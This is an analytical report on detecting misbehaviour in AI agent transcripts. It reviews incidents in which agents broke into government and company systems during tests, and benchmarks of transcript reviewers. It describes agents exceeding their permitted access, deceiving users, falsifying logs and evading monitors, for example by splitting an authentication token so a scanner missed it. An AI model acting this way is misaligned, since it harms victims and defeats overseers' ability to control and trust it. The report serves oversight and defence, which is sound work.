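Despite the delay, the notice was unreliable. OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But its public statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September still said there was no evidence of access to credentials. The difference matters because an agency that knows an intruder has its credentials can replace them immediately.

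Services Australia reviewed its logs after the email arrived, to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. Coverage of the hearing doesn't include what the review found. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, which suggests that the agency's monitoring had raised no useful alert. The logs may still have recorded the agent's commands, but mixed in with ordinary visitors' requests, because the agent sent them through the portal's public interface without an account.

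### Gemini: little published evidence

The Gemini break-ins also happened during a test by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed them after a story in the *Wall Street Journal*. One target had the same name as a fictional company in the test, and Gemini guessed a password to get in. In the other two cases, it found companies' credentials in public online repositories and used them.

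The public knows much less about what these logs contained. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the systems. Google said the model stopped each time after realising it had reached a real company, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. The transcripts should show what Gemini did after it got in and, if they include its reasoning text, why it stopped. Anthropic quoted some of Claude's reasoning and promised to release a redacted transcript, but the reports on Gemini contain nothing comparable.

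The reports also don't say who discovered the break-ins, whether they were found by searching stored transcripts, or why nobody acted on the logs in May or June. Irregular says it told the affected AI companies in late July. Anthropic had told Irregular about the Claude incidents on 27 July, so Anthropic's search may have led to the discovery of Gemini's. Google says it made sure the three companies knew, but the reports don't say whether those companies' own logs showed the break-ins.

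Google told reporters that it hadn't needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a fair point about the model if it did stop by itself, but not about the test environment, which had let Gemini reach the companies.

### A missing record and a record nobody read

A company can find an incident in records nobody has read once it knows what to look for, but no later search can recover a missing record. Anthropic and OpenAI had the records but hadn't read them. If they had deleted everything after 30 days, they would have lost the April transcripts and the record of the Medicare run before they started searching.

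Unauthorised access can also go unnoticed when software reviews the record. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its reasoning text contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. Another model, which graded the research task, did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the responses correct. A company could miss similar behaviour in a customer-service agent if it automatically scores every conversation for accuracy and assumes that this also covers security.

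The Claude incidents were relatively easy to search for because the agents should not have contacted any real company. A business can run a similar check by comparing the addresses its agents contact with a list of permitted ones. That check would not have caught the Medicare break-in if the list had allowed government statistics sites, which the agent needed for its task. A reviewer would have had to examine what the agent sent to the site and notice the commands for the server.

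OpenAI's wider search shows that reviewing old records can be expensive. By October, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models help review about 50 petabytes of data. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. Forlini reports that the latest four all happened in June, but OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

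The backlog may be much larger. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or guardrails. That figure is a poor estimate of the number of break-ins because it includes behaviour the companies deliberately provoked in safety tests. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm.

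Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is much better evidence than not having looked, but outsiders can't judge how strong it is without knowing how often the search would miss a real case.

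Outsiders sometimes find useful traces of agents' activity. WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that Transluce, an AI research lab, found data on the open web about OpenAI agents' activity on US government sites and took it to the company. Transluce also found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. The department said a review of its systems had found no evidence of impact, which is consistent with a failed attempt.

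### What late discovery can still achieve

An organisation that is notified late can still fix the weakness. Services Australia could close the hole in its portal, which a human attacker might have found too. OpenAI's agents had also discovered an exposed access key for a reporting system at Victoria's health department, and that key needed replacing whether or not the agents had done any damage. By the October hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

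A useful notice includes the times of the activity, the network addresses it came from and the requests the agent sent. The victim can then search its own logs without relying on the AI company's summary. The discrepancy over credentials in the Medicare case is a good reason for victims to check their own logs.

AI companies can also use old incidents to improve their monitoring and training. Anthropic observed that only the newest of its three models stopped after recognising a real target, though it cautioned that three uncontrolled incidents were weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all of this activity for misbehaviour. Services Australia had waited 83 days to be alerted, but Kwon told the inquiry that real-time monitoring had let OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to another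 hack within 48 hours.

Late discovery can't undo the theft of data, and it gives others more time to exploit the same vulnerability. PyPI removed Claude's package after an hour, but by then Claude had the security company's credentials. The Medicare portal stayed online for 88 days after the agent broke in, and somebody else could have used the same method during that time. To rule this out, Services Australia would need logs for the whole period the vulnerability existed, including any time before the agent found it.

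When a break-in happens during training, the model may also have learned from it before anyone finds out. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that if a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the model anyway and makes similar cheating more likely. If that happened in June and the company found the transcript in August, it would know what to correct but would still have to retrain the model.

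## Tests of how well people and models find faults in agent transcripts

Suppose a company's staff run 100,000 agent sessions in a year, and 10 of them are harmful. A model reviews every transcript and flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |

Recall is the share of harmful sessions that the reviewer flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that the reviewer flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, here 9 out of 1,009, or 0.9%. At ten minutes per flagged session, an analyst would need about four working weeks to find the nine harmful ones.

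Precision is low mainly because harm is rare. Perfect recall would catch one more harmful session but leave all 1,000 false alarms, while a false-positive rate of 0.01% would leave only about 10. A second reviewer that rechecks the flagged sessions could reduce false alarms by a similar amount. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 8 harmful sessions and 10 false alarms would remain flagged. Two copies of one model would probably share many mistakes, so more false alarms would remain.

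Overall accuracy hides all this, because a reviewer that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of these sessions. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compares automatic detectors with a person who read the same agents' records. One detector judged whether an agent had checked its work. The person answered "no" in 75 of 81 cases, so a detector that always answered "no" would have agreed with the person 93% of the time. The real detector's agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

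Another detector in the paper agreed with the person on all 67 records compared. But the person could see the automatic labels and confirmed each record's labels in one step, which makes agreement more likely. A customer whose supplier advertises "95% accuracy" should ask for recall and the false-positive rate separately, and ask whether the people who checked the results had already seen the software's answers.

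### Finding the step that went wrong

An analyst who knows that a session went wrong still has to find the error. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 records of agents that researched questions or fixed software bugs. Four people with debugging experience marked 841 errors in them, taking 30 to 40 minutes per record. Eight models then had to find the errors and name their types.

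The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research records and 5% on the programming records for identifying both the location and the type of faults. It scored 55% and 24% for location alone. The programming records averaged more than 600,000 tokens, which was too long for three of the eight models to process. Scores also tended to fall as records got longer.

Models may be better at ranking whole sessions. TRAIL's annotators also rated each record from 1 to 5 on qualities including reliability and security, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). Gemini's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the human ratings on the programming records, but only 0.46 on the research records.

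*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a newer test on 143 of these records, with even worse results for automated review. GPT-4o came within two steps of the marked error in 18% of records and never chose the exact step. Always guessing the middle step would have been right in 10% of the research records and 3% of the programming ones. Because GPT-4o dates from 2024, these results are a poor guide to what the best models of autumn 2026 can do.

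Progress is clearer on Who&When, a dataset of failures in systems where several agents work together. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, used logs from 127 such systems. Their best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for the decisive step. By June 2026, *FALAT* (2026), a method that traces how the steps in a log depend on each other, identified the exact step in 46.0% of runs by automatically generated systems and 29.1% of runs by hand-built ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 38.8% and 18.9% without this method, so much of the improvement since 2025 may come from better models.

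*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar best result of 45% on 126 of the automatically generated failures, compared with 12% for random guessing. An analyst could use a tool this accurate to decide where to start reading, but would have to read well beyond the step it suggests.

In all these tests, most of the runs had gone wrong. Every Who&When run failed, and 144 of the 148 TRAIL records contained an error. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often a reviewer would flag a harmless session, which determines most of the workload in the opening example.

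Zhao and colleagues also tested whether methods could tell failed runs from successful ones. They measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The best method scored 0.85 on programming tasks but 0.67 on customer-service tasks. At that rate, a retailer checking its customer-service agent would rank such a pair in the wrong order about a third of the time.

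### Searching thousands of transcripts for unknown problems

Models are more convincing at finding problems that nobody was looking for. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a model to help inspect the logs. They found that some agents searched Hugging Face for the benchmark instead of solving the task, and some misused credit cards while booking flights. A person can confirm a problem like these by reading one transcript, but a list of problems found doesn't show how many cases the inspection missed.

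Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote model-based scanners for four kinds of flaw in tests of AI agents, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. They compared the scanners' results with human grades on 742 transcripts. The scanners found real flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people were unlikely to find without help. They also missed some flaws, and their performance varied substantially with the benchmark, the kind of flaw and the model. The human graders could see the scanners' output, so they may have overlooked some of the flaws the scanners missed.

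Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts a team must check without finding a violation before it can conclude that violations are rare. If a scanner catches only half of all violations, the team must check about 120 transcripts and find none to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more. By the same reasoning, a company using that scanner would need to check about 60,000 sessions and find no harm to rule out a rate of one harmful session in 10,000. If it scanned 2,000 sessions and harm occurred at that rate, it would have about a 10% chance of finding a case.

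People aren't a dependable standard either. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small errors with serious effects when they checked a detailed display of an agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but weren't meaningfully more accurate. A security team that buys a new review screen should therefore test its analysts on cases with known answers, because asking them whether the screen helps would mostly measure their confidence.

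### Forbidden commands and believable reports

Transcripts are most useful when an agent breaks a clear rule. If an agent meant to summarise contracts runs a command to delete a backup, the command appears in the tool call. A reviewer who knows the agent's task can recognise the problem from that one line, and a text search might find it without a model.

Some agents also try to hide what they did. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the report, METR collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 of them involved some deception by an agent that knowingly went beyond its task. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case where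 an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

That conclusion is limited because the collection includes only incidents that somebody had already noticed. METR says it can't rule out much more severe ones that companies missed or didn't disclose. It took 18 incidents from its own tests, 21 from Anthropic's published reports on its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. The large share from Anthropic may reflect how much it publishes rather than how its agents behave. The finding about erased evidence became less reassuring after the Hugging Face attack, in which agents falsified parts of their transcripts.

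A believable false report takes more work to detect than a forbidden command. Suppose an agent compares 240 invoices with payments, finds that 236 match, and reports that all of them do. The tool results contain the four mismatches, but a reviewer has to count them or rerun the comparison. Someone who reads only the agent's final message would see nothing wrong.

Even a careful check may not settle reports that depend on judgment. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level statistical training assessed 40 data analyses written by agents, three reviewers to each. They often disagreed about whether an analysis contained a major error, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.30. An AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40. The paper warns that a researcher could steer an agent towards a preferred conclusion using only reasonable methods. The transcript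 would contain every choice the agent made, but a reviewer might not be able to call any of them a violation.

Reviewers also have trouble when an agent ignores something from much earlier in a session. In TRAIL, nearly every model scored zero at identifying these errors. In one example, an agent printed an entire output although its system prompt had set a limit of 500 characters. Claude Enterprise transcripts omit the system prompt, so no reviewer could check the output against that limit.

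Harm spread over many sessions can be invisible in each one. If someone uses an agent to look up 40 customers every working day and copies the results into a private file, they will have 10,000 customer records after 250 days, but each session will look like ordinary office work. To catch this, the company has to first compare totals across sessions, such as the number of different customers each account looks up in a month, and then read the sessions of accounts that stand out.

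### Reviewing a sequence of actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem within single long sessions. A model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string that grants access. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces, and joined them when its code ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token.

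A person reading the transcript could easily have understood this, because the model wrote that it was getting around the scanner. The scanner failed because it looked for one pattern at a time.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far. If the model appears to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and ask the user to check. CatchBench offers some support for judging a session before it ends. On programming tasks, the best early-warning method scored an average of 0.82 across four stages of the run, compared with 0.85 for the best method on finished runs. But those scores are for predicting failed tasks, and an agent can complete its task by breaking the rules.

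To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The company says the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that everything they missed was low severity. It gives no figures for recall or false alarms. The model didn't always repeat its original behaviour in the replays. OpenAI had also used observed failures to improve the model and its safeguards, so new kinds of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

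The severity ratings are also debatable. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop. It timed out before it took effect. On a company's production server, an administrator would probably want an alert for that command whether or not it worked.

OpenAI says it deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt users less often. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. But it published this on 20 July, the day it discovered that agents in a different internal test had attacked Hugging Face, and a monitor on one model can't catch agents it doesn't cover.

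### What reasoning text adds

Reviewers do much better when they can read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the company's "Monitoring Monitorability" study, covers 13 tests in 24 environments. In some tests, the researchers changed the agent's environment, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a reviewer could tell why the agent's behaviour had changed. In others, the reviewer had to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the agent had cheated.

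In almost every setting, reviewers that saw the reasoning text did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. They also gained more from extra computing time. But reviewers did very poorly on one test of sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. OpenAI cautions that its tests may not be realistic enough to predict how well reviewers would detect misbehaviour in ordinary use.

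A reviewer can score high in this study and still raise an unmanageable number of false alarms. OpenAI plots results as "G-mean²", which multiplies recall by the share of harmless cases the reviewer doesn't flag. The reviewer in the opening example would score 0.89 out of 1, even though more than 99% of its alarms are false.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which covers models that run text through the same layers several times, also finds that reviewers do much worse with actions alone. The paper gives one possible reason for the difference. In several examples from a small model, more loops produced a shorter final answer that no longer mentioned the hint it had relied on, while the reasoning text still did. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

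For companies that use ChatGPT or Claude, the relevant results are those based on actions and outputs alone, because the vendors' customer records omit reasoning text. An investigator could try asking the agent afterwards whether it did anything questionable. OpenAI found that such questions helped reviewers, but less so when they saw the agent's answer without its new reasoning. The investigator should export the session first, since a follow-up question adds to the record.

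Vendors may also be losing some of their own advantage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, says the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when instructed to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease". OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

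OpenAI also says that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. If the reviewer relied on reasoning text, part of that drop could be because it had less of that text to check. Astra also respected security limits more often in OpenAI's other tests, which suggests that at least some of the improvement is real, but the overview doesn't separate the two effects.

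OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI doesn't say in its overview whether it tells customers when their agents trigger a flag, so a company that deploys Astra should ask.

### Applying laboratory figures to a company's logs

None of these scores is a good estimate of how well a reviewer would do on a particular company's sessions. The tests mostly measure how well reviewers find ordinary mistakes. In TRAIL, 42% of the marked errors were badly formatted outputs or failures to follow instructions, and the researchers had added restrictions to the programming tasks to provoke errors. A model could be good at finding such mistakes and poor at recognising theft, or the reverse.

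Some methods also succeed because of accidents in the test data. In one CatchBench test, software must find capabilities that an agent has but doesn't need. In one of the test's six collections, the capability the task required was always listed first. A rule based only on this order found all 510 unnecessary capabilities without a mistake, but it would be useless in a company that ordered its lists differently.

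The records differ too. Zhao and colleagues point out that a weak method and a record without enough evidence can produce the same low score. To find out which problem it has, a company can create test sessions, keep the complete record of each, and give the reviewer both that record and the vendor's version. If the reviewer finds the fault only in the complete record, the company should fix the size limits or collect more telemetry before paying for a better model.

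The company can estimate its false-positive rate from everyday use, because nearly all its sessions are harmless. Recall is harder to measure. In the opening example, the reviewer left 98,991 sessions unflagged, one of which was harmful. An analyst who read 500 of those at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding it.

Planting harmful sessions in a test environment is a more practical way to measure recall. If the company plants 50 and the reviewer flags 45, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The estimate applies only to harm that resembles the planted sessions. Sessions that only contain forbidden commands would test the easiest kind of detection, so the set should also include false reports with believable numbers and thefts split across several sessions.
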